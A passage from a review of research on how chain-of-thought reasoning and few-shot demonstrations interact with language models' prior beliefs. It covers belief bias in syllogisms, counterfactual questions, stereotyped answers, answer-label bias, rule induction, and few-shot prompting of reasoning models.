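They counted arguments with invented words as unbelievable. Their totals imply that the group where logic and belief agree contained 18 valid and 64 invalid arguments, while the group where they conflict contained 58 valid and 20 invalid. A model that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second. It would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points, even though the content had no effect on its answers.

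The last column below estimates the size of this effect for several models. The estimate is based on each model's overall accuracy on valid and on invalid arguments, and assumes that belief didn't affect either accuracy.

| Model | Logic and belief agree | They conflict | Reported bias | Expected without belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 | 46.9 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 | 31.6 | 23 |
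| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 | 28.0 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 | −25 |

Llama 3.2 3B recognised only 16% of the valid arguments, and its general tendency to reject arguments explains most of its score. Gemma 3 27B tended to accept them instead, so its negative score probably masks an ordinary belief bias of about 11 points. The near-zero scores of the best models are more reliable, because a model that gets almost every answer right can't show much of either bias.

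The four prompting conditions differed little in accuracy. The models averaged 82.7% without demonstrations. One demonstration lowered this by about half a point, and an instruction to think step by step lowered it by about 0.2 points. Four demonstrations lowered it to 79.1%, even though they were evenly split between valid and invalid arguments and included a belief-bias trap. Of 6,720 answers, the four demonstrations changed 546 from wrong to right and 786 from right to wrong. The average drop was significant in one statistical test and narrowly missed significance in another. All the prompts, including the step-by-step one, asked for a one-word reply, so models that do not reason before replying had little chance to write out steps. The bias scores pool all four conditions, so it is unclear whether the demonstrations reduced bias while lowering accuracy.

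Plain syllogisms no longer reveal much about the strongest models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was already 99.6% accurate on them. Related biases persist in harder tasks. *DERELAB* (2026) examined how models revise a conclusion when new evidence goes against it, for example when a rule turns out to have an exception. The models' prior beliefs had a significant effect in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

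Belief bias was also the subject of a 2026 competition in the SemEval series, which compares language-processing systems on shared tasks. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the competition combined accuracy and bias in one score:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Some entrants left the decision to a procedure outside the language model. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), the model translates the argument into logical formulas and a theorem prover judges them. The system in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reduces each argument to its abstract form, and a fixed procedure then checks it. The same paper concludes that there is no simple and effective way yet to separate content from logic, especially across several languages.

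### Similar directions for validity and plausibility

One reason for the difficulty may lie in how models represent the two properties. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated belief bias separately for valid and invalid arguments and averaged the two results, so a model that always answers "invalid" scores zero. For Qwen2.5-32B without demonstrations, the calculation is

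½ · [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] = 34.8 points

The first bracket compares valid arguments with plausible and implausible conclusions, and the second compares invalid arguments with implausible and plausible ones.

They then looked for each property in the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers at every layer:

1. Record the state just before the model answers, for many syllogisms.
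2. Average the states that precede "valid", average those that precede "invalid", and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction for validity.
3. Do the same for single statements that the model judges true or false, which gives a direction for plausibility.
4. Add or subtract a direction while the model answers, and count how many answers change.

In the late layers, the validity and plausibility directions could each reverse nearly all the judgements they came from. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 between validity and two unrelated properties. In some late layers, adding the plausibility direction changed many judgements about validity, and vice versa. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, those with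 more similar directions tended to show more belief bias.

A correction aimed at one judgement can therefore also change the other. A prompt that makes a model more willing to accept a valid argument that whales walk may also make it more willing to accept an invalid argument that roses are flowers. In the log-odds formula, this would raise the starting point for every argument, not only the valid ones. To avoid this, demonstrations would have to include both valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and invalid arguments with believable ones, unlike PaLM's Modus Tollens examples, which all ended in "Yes". Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test demonstrations, so this is an inference from how the directions behave.

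In one experiment, researchers tried to separate the model's judgments of validity and plausibility. They took the model's average internal state while it judged validity, subtracted its average state while it judged plausibility, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's state at one layer. Belief bias fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21.3 to 4.3 in Qwen3-14B, though these figures are probably optimistic because the researchers picked the layer that gave the best results. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they were less concentrated in cases where logic and belief conflict.

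Chain of thought raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy to 94.6% and lowered its bias to 9.6 points, and Qwen3-14B's bias fell to 1.4 points. The two directions remained about as similar as before, so the written steps seem to reduce the bias without separating the representations. The benefit is not reliable, however. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes chains of thought that show the same bias as direct answers, including one in which the model reasoned that birds are obviously not cows. The prompt in that study asked models to reason in only a few sentences.

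Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from training data, where valid arguments usually have true premises. A model would then seldom see a valid argument for something false.

### Setting one fact aside and keeping the rest

A model can solve a syllogism while ignoring everything it believes, because the premises contain all the information it needs. Counterfactual questions are harder in this respect, because the model must set one fact aside and still use others. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give this example: "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, replace the fact that Paris is in France with the premise, and answer "Italy".

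A model that ignores the premise answers "France". The opposite mistake is to follow a premise that is irrelevant to the question. If New York were in Canada, the Eiffel Tower would still be in France, but a model that merely repeats the country in the premise would answer "Canada".

For their main test, Yamin and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing scores 50%. They tested GPT-4o with and without chain of thought, and GPT-5 in its thinking mode.

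| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known fact | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it cause damage to infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds a new fact | Heavy rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts a known fact | Heavy rain causes deserts to expand. Does it promote cactus growth? | about 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | high, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

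Chain of thought did not make the models accurate when the premise contradicted their learned priors. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples with written reasoning raised its accuracy to about 90% for new facts, but only marginally for contradictions. The low scores are partly due to the test questions. It is debatable whether expanding deserts would help cacti, and a model could reasonably answer that heavy rain harms them. The Eiffel Tower question has a clearer answer, so the 50% figure may overstate how badly these models handle counterfactuals in general.

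Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on an artificial set of facts, so they could control exactly which facts the models learned. When fine-tuned on counterfactual questions, these models first learned to repeat the item named in the premise. That gives the right answer to questions like the one about the Eiffel Tower, but the models never did well on questions with an irrelevant premise, even though these made up a third of the training examples. Models trained on counterfactual questions from the start learned to handle every type.

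In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on six datasets of logical problems, using chain of thought and telling the models to rely only on the premises. On valid arguments, accuracy averaged 72% when the conclusion matched the models' knowledge and 58% when it contradicted it. The gap did not widen with longer arguments, but it did vary with the type of logic. It was small for arguments of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B" and about 32 percentage points for "A or B; not A; therefore B".

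Some of the gap in studies like these may arise because the counterfactual questions are harder. *MemoReason* (2026) notes that rewriting a passage to make it counterfactual can also change its sentence structure and where the evidence appears. It builds factual and fictitious versions from the same templates, and models still did worse on the fictitious ones. Newer models have not fully closed the gap. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about the long-term consequences of a counterfactual change. All were far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the consequences follow more stable rules.

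A structured prompt called Flag & Reason did help in Joishy and colleagues' experiments. In the first turn, the model labels a premise or conclusion as true or false in the real world. In the second, it receives the logical question. This cut the average gap from 14 to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4 points, but the gain disappeared when they put both requests into one prompt. They argue that the separate first turn lets the model acknowledge its belief and set it aside. The gain might also come from the extra text the first turn gives the model to work with. Asking a neutral question in that turn would have helped to rule this out.

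Neither of the two 2025 studies on counterfactual questions tested demonstrations, but the copying shortcut in the small models shows what such demonstrations would need to rule out. Suppose a demonstration pairs the question "If Rome were in Spain, in which country would the Colosseum stand?" with the answer "Spain". A model could reach that answer through the intended reasoning or by repeating the country in the premise. A second demonstration with an irrelevant premise would rule out copying, and a rationale could state which fact to replace and which to keep.

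## When writing out the reasoning strengthens the default

Written steps often improve answers, but the model writes them itself, and the first ones can come from its prior. In the 998+109 puzzle, once a model has written the sum 1107, the most likely continuation is the sum's first digit, so the rationale ends up supporting the default answer.

Writing out the reasoning makes the default answer more common only if rationales start out favouring it more often than the model would choose it directly, or if the rationale weakens the influence of demonstrations that pointed to another answer. There is evidence for both effects. Without them, the default's share stays the same. For example, if a model gives the default answer 60% of the time when answering directly, 60% of its rationales start out favouring the default, and every rationale ends with the answer it first favoured, the share remains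 60%.

### Answers that precede the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, 2026) tested whether models have an answer before they write any reasoning. Their prompts contained four demonstrations with written reasoning and stopped just before the model's own first step. They recorded the model's internal state at that point and used it to predict the answer the model would give after reasoning. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

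Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUC was above 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and for judging whether social behaviour is acceptable. It was 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where the models apparently worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the model's internal state towards the opposite answer while it was writing. This often reversed correct answers, and some rationales changed to support the new answer. In one, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support the answer that a sentence about Messi was plausible. In others, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. They also intervened on the final answer's tokens, so part of the effect may not have come through the reasoning.

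A model's early answer may still change. When the researchers replaced the rationale with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted a misleading rationale instead, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task changed in every model. So a model that doesn't need a rationale may still follow one, and a demonstration could change the answer by changing the reasoning steps.

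The strength of the prior may also affect what the model writes. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured this strength by the probabilities a model gave to the options when it answered directly. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, Mistral-7B wrote shorter rationales when it was confident, with more in favour of one answer and less against the others. It tended to keep its confident answers after reasoning, whether they were right or wrong. As the model became more confident in a wrong answer, more of its errors came from the rationale itself rather than from the step between rationale and answer. These are correlations, and easy questions may need less explanation.

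Across the three models tested, reasoning raised accuracy on AQuA's algebra problems by 13 to 28 points. On PIQA, which tests practical physical knowledge, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. Without reasoning, the models scored only 22% to 29% on AQuA, so they had few correct default answers to lose.

In arithmetic, the steps clearly contribute to the answer. Garcia stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of their GSM8K solutions and asked for the answer. The models could almost never give it after the early steps, and it emerged gradually over the course of the solution.

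### Stereotyped answers from 2023 to 2026

When a model writes out its reasoning, it can use a stereotype as a premise. *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a Mormon man and a Hindu man are talking about their families, and the question is which of them has more than one wife. The text doesn't settle this. When the model answered directly, it correctly chose "Not enough info". With zero-shot chain of thought, it began by writing that Mormonism allows polygamy and then chose the Mormon man.

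Shaikh and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-3 on three stereotype benchmarks, counting only "unknown" answers as unbiased. Writing out the reasoning lowered the share of these answers by 8.8 points on average. For text-davinci-002 the drop was about 18 points, including a fall from 78% to 53% in one setting. But for text-davinci-003, the newest of the three, the share rose by about 2 points on average. Because guesses that went against a stereotype also counted as biased, the results measure how often a model guessed without evidence more than how often it stereotyped.

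Later results are less alarming. In *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025) used BBQ, the benchmark that contains the question about the two men, to compare two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same sizes. The reasoning models were more accurate on ambiguous questions, scoring 90% against 82% in the smaller pair and 95% against 93% in the larger.

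Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning often amplifies stereotypes. Their bias score is hard to interpret, because the formula makes a higher score better, while their discussion treats it as worse. Multiplying the error rate by the share of stereotyped errors gives a rough check:

| Model | Stereotyped answers, by the formula | Stereotyped answers, by the discussion |
|---|---|---|
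| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.9% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.5% | 2.6% |

On either reading, the reasoning models gave about as many stereotyped answers as their counterparts, or fewer. Their wrong rationales often started neutral and became stereotyped later, which is a different failure from justifying a first step. When the researchers removed the stereotyped steps and gave the remaining steps to an ordinary model, its accuracy rose.

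Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *BiasTrace*, found error rates of only 0.16% to 2.28% on ambiguous BBQ questions for Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B, but 48.4% to 82.7% of those errors matched the stereotype. In the Qwen3 models, the strongest predictor of a stereotyped answer was overthinking, meaning that the rationale repeatedly expressed doubt about its own reasoning or returned to the same options. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) suggests a possible cause. It reports that reasoning models reflect repeatedly when their initial answer conflicts with their reasoning, and that attention to the question during reflection probably revives the initial answer.

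A warning about bias lowered Qwen3-14B's errors on ambiguous questions from 1.30% to 0.16%, but raised its errors from 11% to 29% on questions where the text gave the answer. In most of the new errors, the model answered "unknown". Shaikh and colleagues left demonstrations out of their study partly because a model could learn from them to repeat neutral answers. As with syllogisms, a useful set of demonstrations would therefore need both ambiguous questions and questions that the text answers.

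### Preferences among the labels A to D

Reasoning about a question ought to reduce a preference for one answer label. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, found the opposite in Llama 3.1 8B. They used MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, and proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the model a blank question whose four options all read "CHOICE" and measured the probability of each letter as the answer. The average over all orders of the letters is the label's base rate. A had the highest, followed by D, B and C.
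2. For each real question, they asked about every option in turn whether the model believed it was the most correct. The option with the highest probability of "Yes" counted as its answer.
3. They did this without reasoning, after up to 100 tokens of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and after reasoning that began "Let's evaluate choice A step by step", with a separate rationale for each option.
4. For each subject, they correlated the four base rates with how often the model chose each label. The square of the correlation, r², is the share of the variation in choices that the base rates account for.

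| Condition | r² with base rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.68 | 37.96% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.93 | 35.56% |
| Reasoning about each option | 0.35 | 42.79% |
| Correct answers | 0.08 | – |

After ordinary reasoning, the model chose C almost every time and never chose D. Moore and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, in which the model settles on an answer early and then reasons in favour of it.

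The data from Moore and colleagues support a narrower conclusion, that reasoning strengthened an existing lean towards C. It didn't shift answers towards the label with the highest base rate. C had the lowest base rate of the four, so the correlation was negative, which Moore and colleagues say they can't explain. The relationship also almost disappeared when they measured the base rates with the same "Yes" questions they used for the answers, with r² values of 0.11, 0.0008 and 0.12.

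Four labels are also very few for a correlation. If four pairs of values are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely. A correlation at least as strong as 0.96 (r² = 0.93) would occur about 4% of the time, and one at least as strong as 0.82 (r² = 0.68) about 18% of the time. Repeating the calculation for 57 subjects adds little, because the base rates are the same each time and the lean towards C is largely the same too.

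The 100-token limit may have contributed to the effect. A rationale cut off before its conclusion gives the model little reason to prefer any option, so its "Yes" may depend on the letter in the question. The published version of the study, *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast*, claims the effect only for some prompting methods.

The improvement from reasoning about each option is easier to interpret, because prompts such as "Let's evaluate choice B" set where the reasoning starts without giving the model a solved problem to imitate. Every option gets its own rationale, so an early preference can't determine which one the model discusses. The model also has four times as many rationales to work from, which may account for some of the 4.8-point gain over answering without reasoning. The study leaves open whether demonstrations that weigh every option would work as well.

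### Emotions and moral judgements

People can reasonably disagree about which emotion a comment expresses, so the labels in a dataset reflect its annotators' standards. If those standards differ from the model's priors, the model has to learn them from the demonstrations. Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, tested whether models can do this when the demonstrations include reasoning. They used online comments labelled with seven groups of emotions and texts labelled with six moral foundations, such as care, loyalty and authority.

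Experts wrote the rationales for the demonstrations. To estimate what the models would do without useful evidence, the researchers drew the texts, rationales and labels independently of one another:

p(x, y, r) = p(x) · p(y) · p(r)

Chochlakis and colleagues prompted the model with demonstrations that mismatched texts, rationales and labels. A comment about a lost pet, for example, might come with a rationale about an insult and the label "optimism". Such a prompt shows the format and the available labels but not how the labels relate to the text. The researchers call the model's answers after these prompts its reasoning prior. They compared these answers, and the dataset's own labels, with the model's answers after 15 genuine demonstrations.

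After genuine demonstrations, the larger and newer models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini, gave answers closer to the reasoning prior than to the dataset's labels. Smaller and older models responded more to random rationales. Adding rationales to the demonstrations greatly improved the smallest model's results on emotions but hardly helped the best models, and it did not improve results on the moral texts.

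The larger models could write a sensible rationale whatever the demonstrations contained. Human judges found 99% of GPT-4o mini's rationales about moral texts reasonable after genuine demonstrations and 81% after random ones. The share of labels that followed from the rationale fell much further, from 87% to 48%. Here, random demonstrations mainly disrupted the step from reasoning to answer, P(a | X, q, r), and had less effect on the reasoning itself, P(r | X, q). On emotions, the labels followed from the rationales as often after random demonstrations as after genuine ones.

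This seems to contradict the finding that larger models follow flipped labels more readily, but flipping labels is one simple rule, and 32 demonstrations make it clear. Fifteen comments with plausible labels give much less evidence of how one group of annotators differs from another, and a strong model can find a reason for most of the labels without changing its standards.

The comparison probably overstates the prior's influence, because two sets of answers from the same model share its tendencies, such as missing sarcasm, and would resemble each other even if the demonstrations had some effect. The tests used only 100 texts from each dataset, and disagreement among annotators limits how closely any model can match the labels.

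### Rules that the model must infer from examples

In the tasks above, the default is an answer or a standard that the model brings with it. Reasoning can also do harm when the demonstrations are the only source of the rule. Consider these three examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 | 41, 0, 89 |
| 43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22 | 22 |
| 20, 89, 0, 53, 73 | 53, 73 |

The rule is to keep everything after the first zero. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 8,594 problems of this kind from nine datasets of number lists, grids of symbols and invented languages. The prompt contained the same answer-only demonstrations whether the model answered directly or reasoned first.

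Direct answers were 5.1 points more accurate than chain-of-thought answers, a relative advantage of 20%, which implies averages of roughly 30% and 25%. More elaborate ways of reasoning did even worse. One, in which the model imagines three experts discussing the problem, scored 9.6 points lower than direct answering. The relative advantage of direct answers was 42% on symbolic tasks and 10% on textual ones. On the two datasets where the researchers varied the number of demonstrations, the gap grew as the number rose from 3 to 15.

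Zheng and colleagues first considered distance as an explanation. A rationale puts hundreds of tokens between the demonstrations and the answer, which may weaken the demonstrations' influence. They had models produce irrelevant text before answering, either by reciting Shakespeare's sonnets or by counting down from a number. Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer. They also placed the models' own rationales, with the conclusions removed, before the demonstrations. This restored much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

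The content of the rationales must have hurt performance, in addition to any effect of distance. On two datasets, models did better after reciting irrelevant text than after reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer.

The researchers next tested finding a rule separately from applying it. On number lists and an invented language, models were more reliable at applying a rule they had been given than at working one out from examples. In the invented language, they stated the right rule and applied it correctly on only 5.3% of problems. Their accuracy with chain of thought was 16.7%, so many of their correct answers followed a wrong rationale.

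Llama-3.1-405B did this with the rule about zeros. Given the list 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93, it wrote that the output contains numbers that come after a larger number. Its program for that rule would have returned 89, 21, 53, 40, but its final answer was the correct one, 53, 40, 93.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations affect the answer both through the stated rule and through a route that bypasses it. Among answers that were correct after reasoning, a wrong stated rule paired with a correct direct answer was 7.5 times as common as the reverse on number lists, and 3.6 times as common in the invented language. A rationale can therefore do harm by adding a wrong rule and by weakening the route that bypasses the rule.

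This differs from confirmation bias, since the study didn't measure which rules the models favoured beforehand, but the result can be similar. In the log-odds formula, a long rationale may reduce the evidence from each demonstration without changing the prior, which would shift the balance towards the default.

### Whether reasoning models escape the effect

Reasoning models can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. Zheng and colleagues compared three of them with ordinary models that answered directly, on one symbolic, one textual and one pattern-completion dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of these models.

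| Model | Method | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 27.5 | 30.8 | 21.1 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Direct | 24.8 | 36.0 | 24.3 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 28.9 | 24.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 30.2 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 18.7 | 13.0 | 8.8 | 13.5 |

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base version. R1, the reasoning model, did better than V3 on two datasets and worse on COGS, where the model translates sentences into a formal notation. Their averages were nearly equal. Across all the models compared, the reasoning models generated about 40 times as many tokens as the non-reasoning models.

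Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, come closer to testing a prior. They showed models short records of games in which some rules were standard and others invented, such as a chess piece moving in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified over 90% of the standard rules. On one invented chess rule, ordinary models such as GPT-4o reached 55% to 65% accuracy, while reasoning models, including o3, stayed below 25%. It is uncertain how much of this gap is due to reasoning, because the two groups also differed in other ways, and two of the four reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters.

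Newer results on ARC, a set of grid puzzles that Zheng and colleagues also used, suggest the opposite. In 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, listed Claude Opus 4 with extended thinking at 8.6% and o3 at 6.5% on the harder second version, while Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick scored zero without extended thinking. In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a winning score of 91.25% in the competition on that version, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The low scores of 2025 are therefore out of date, and AI systems can now infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples. But the winning entries are purpose-built systems that adapt to each puzzle, so their scores don't measure what a rationale adds to an ordinary prompt.

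### When to include a rationale

Cox and colleagues made their answer-only demonstrations by removing the rationales from the reasoned ones, so the accuracy figures for the two can be compared fairly directly. The table shows averages across their five models. The last column shows how well a model's internal state before the reasoning predicted its final answer.

| Task | Answer-only | Reasoned | AUC |
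|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.75 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.91 |
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 1.00 |
| Acceptability of social behaviour | 85.8% | 85.6% | 1.00 |

The models also wrote their own reasoning only in the second condition, so the gains reflect both changes. Demonstrations with reasoning suit tasks where the answer depends on intermediate results, such as deduction, word problems and addition in base nine. They also suit tasks with a misleading default when the prompt writer can state the right method, as with PaLM and the unexpected endings in Pattern Matching Suppression. The sports result shows that a rationale can help even when the answer is fairly predictable in advance, perhaps because the rationale brings up a relevant fact.

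Answer-only demonstrations are the better first choice when the model can follow a pattern but can't describe it reliably, or when the task calls for a quick judgement that written steps do little to improve. They are shorter, so more of them fit in the prompt, and the model follows them closely when it answers directly. For emotions and moral judgements, neither answer-only nor chain-of-thought demonstrations did much to move strong models towards the annotators' standards.

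These recommendations still allow rationales for unfamiliar rules. The prompts in *The Curse of CoT* never stated the rule, so the model had to find it while it reasoned. Since models were better at applying a rule than at finding one, rationales that state the rule and apply it should avoid much of the loss, although Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

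## Demonstrations given to models trained to reason

In 2022, models often needed a demonstration to get them to write out steps. Recent models do this without an example because their training includes large amounts of worked reasoning. A demonstration therefore adds less, and its style or method may interfere with one that already works. This applies to strong instruction-tuned models as well as reasoning models.

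### A scoring error on GSM8K

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Most of their models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer in a box.

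The usual scoring script for GSM8K ignored the model's boxed answer and took the last number in the response. In one solution, the correct boxed answer was 6, but the script recorded 12. Few-shot prompts beat zero-shot ones under this script, but zero-shot came out ahead when Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed answer instead. That comparison was uneven because they had corrected only the zero-shot scores. They then used the corrected script throughout and tried seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations. Few-shot accuracy was still usually equal to or below zero-shot accuracy. When they varied the number of demonstrations, few-shot prompts occasionally did better by about 0.2 points, or roughly three GSM8K questions.

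They also masked parts of the demonstrations with "xxx", still using the old script. Accuracy fell when they masked the questions, fell further when they masked the solutions too, and returned to the zero-shot level when they also masked the closing words "So the answer is", so the closing words alone had kept some of the benefit. In later tests they masked half the words in each demonstration or shuffled all the words, and accuracy hardly changed in most settings. Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with half the words masked.

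These results suggest that the demonstrations affected the format of the response. The benefit appeared when the script depended on how the response ended, remained when the demonstrations contained no reasoning, and mostly disappeared when the script was corrected to find the answer properly. Weak and older models such as Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen 7B still improved substantially under the corrected script, so the demonstrations must have helped them solve the problems. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B already did best without demonstrations.

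Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, ran a separate test on GSM8K with three models from 2024. Mistral tuned one of them, Mathstral, for mathematics. The demonstrations were either human-written solutions from the dataset or correct solutions by the model itself. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last two columns show the best result with 1 to 16 demonstrations.

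| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Dataset solutions | Model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

The scoring method affected the results here too. With one demonstration from the dataset, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a script searched for the dataset's answer marker and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its answer as a number.

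But format can't explain why Mathstral lost about ten points, since the loss remained when the model restated its answers. Pushkin and colleagues describe a trade-off between guidance and distraction. A demonstration guides the model towards writing steps, but distracts it by making it adopt somebody else's style. Llama still needed the guidance. In one problem about mixing fruit drinks, it wrote the wrong answer first, reached the right one halfway through its explanation, then returned to the wrong one. Mathstral solved the same problem in order without any prompting. Demonstrations drawn from the model's own solutions require little change of style, which would explain why they worked better than the dataset's.

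Mathstral's loss conflicts with the conclusion of Cheng and colleagues that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations, as do some of the figures in their own paper. Llama 3.1 8B made almost the same number of errors on GSM8K with no demonstrations as with eight, but it got only 91 of the same questions wrong both times. It missed another 92 only without demonstrations and 91 only with them, so the demonstrations changed the outcome on 183 of 1,319 questions. Any rewording of the prompt might do the same, so this doesn't show that the model learned anything from the demonstrations.

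### Why GSM8K says little about misleading defaults

On GSM8K, the demonstrations use ordinary arithmetic, which is already the model's default method. The log-odds formula explains why they then seem to do nothing. With the invented values used earlier (γ = 1.2 and α = 0.5), eight demonstrations add 3.4 to the log-odds of the demonstrated method. If the prior opposes that method (b = −3), its probability rises from 4.7% to about 60%. If the prior already favours it (b = 4), its probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.9%.

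A model could therefore respond strongly to demonstrations and still show no change in accuracy on GSM8K. As with the 2022 ablation study, settling the question would take a task where the demonstrations and the model's default reasoning lead to different answers. Cheng and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B paid little attention to the demonstrations while generating its response, but this may be because they showed something the model already does.

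### What developers recommend

In 2025, DeepSeek discouraged few-shot prompts for its reasoning model R1. According to Wang, Liang and colleagues, the company warned that such prompts might lower the accuracy of reasoning models and ran its own evaluations without demonstrations.

OpenAI gives milder advice in *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to models such as o3 and o4-mini. It says developers should avoid instructions like "think step by step", because these models reason anyway. It recommends starting without demonstrations and adding a few if the output has to meet complex requirements. The examples should match the instructions closely, since a mismatch can produce poor results.

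OpenAI now lists that guide under its legacy interfaces, but its newer advice still allows demonstrations. *Prompt engineering*, which suggests GPT-5.5 as the default model, recommends a handful of varied examples to steer a model towards a new task. Its sample prompt contains three product reviews with labels but no reasoning. In the *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, OpenAI advises developers to define the outcome and let the model choose how to reach it, because prompts that spell out the process can narrow the model's search. Answer-only demonstrations fit this advice because they show only the desired outcome. Demonstrations that include reasoning also prescribe a method, which makes sense mainly when the model's own method is wrong.

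### DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a demonstration

One explanation for the harm is that the demonstrations were too simple. The standard ones were written for weaker models, and their short solutions might hold a reasoning model back. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues tested this with full reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. For each test question, they searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the most similar questions and put their traces in the prompt.

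The experiments used five reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters, drawn from the Qwen3 family and DeepSeek's R1 distillations, which are smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The tests were AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, even for the distilled models, whose training data was in the same style as the demonstrations. On AIME, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, one demonstration lowered it by 1 to 5%, and three by 4 to 8%.

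Length may account for some of the loss with three demonstrations. The traces retrieved for AIME averaged 6,142 tokens, followed by written answers of about 750 tokens. Three demonstrations therefore took up more than 20,000 of the roughly 32,000 tokens the models had for the prompt and their own reasoning combined. The remaining 12,000 or so may have been too few to finish some of the hard problems. The limit is less likely to have caused the loss with one demonstration, which left much more room.

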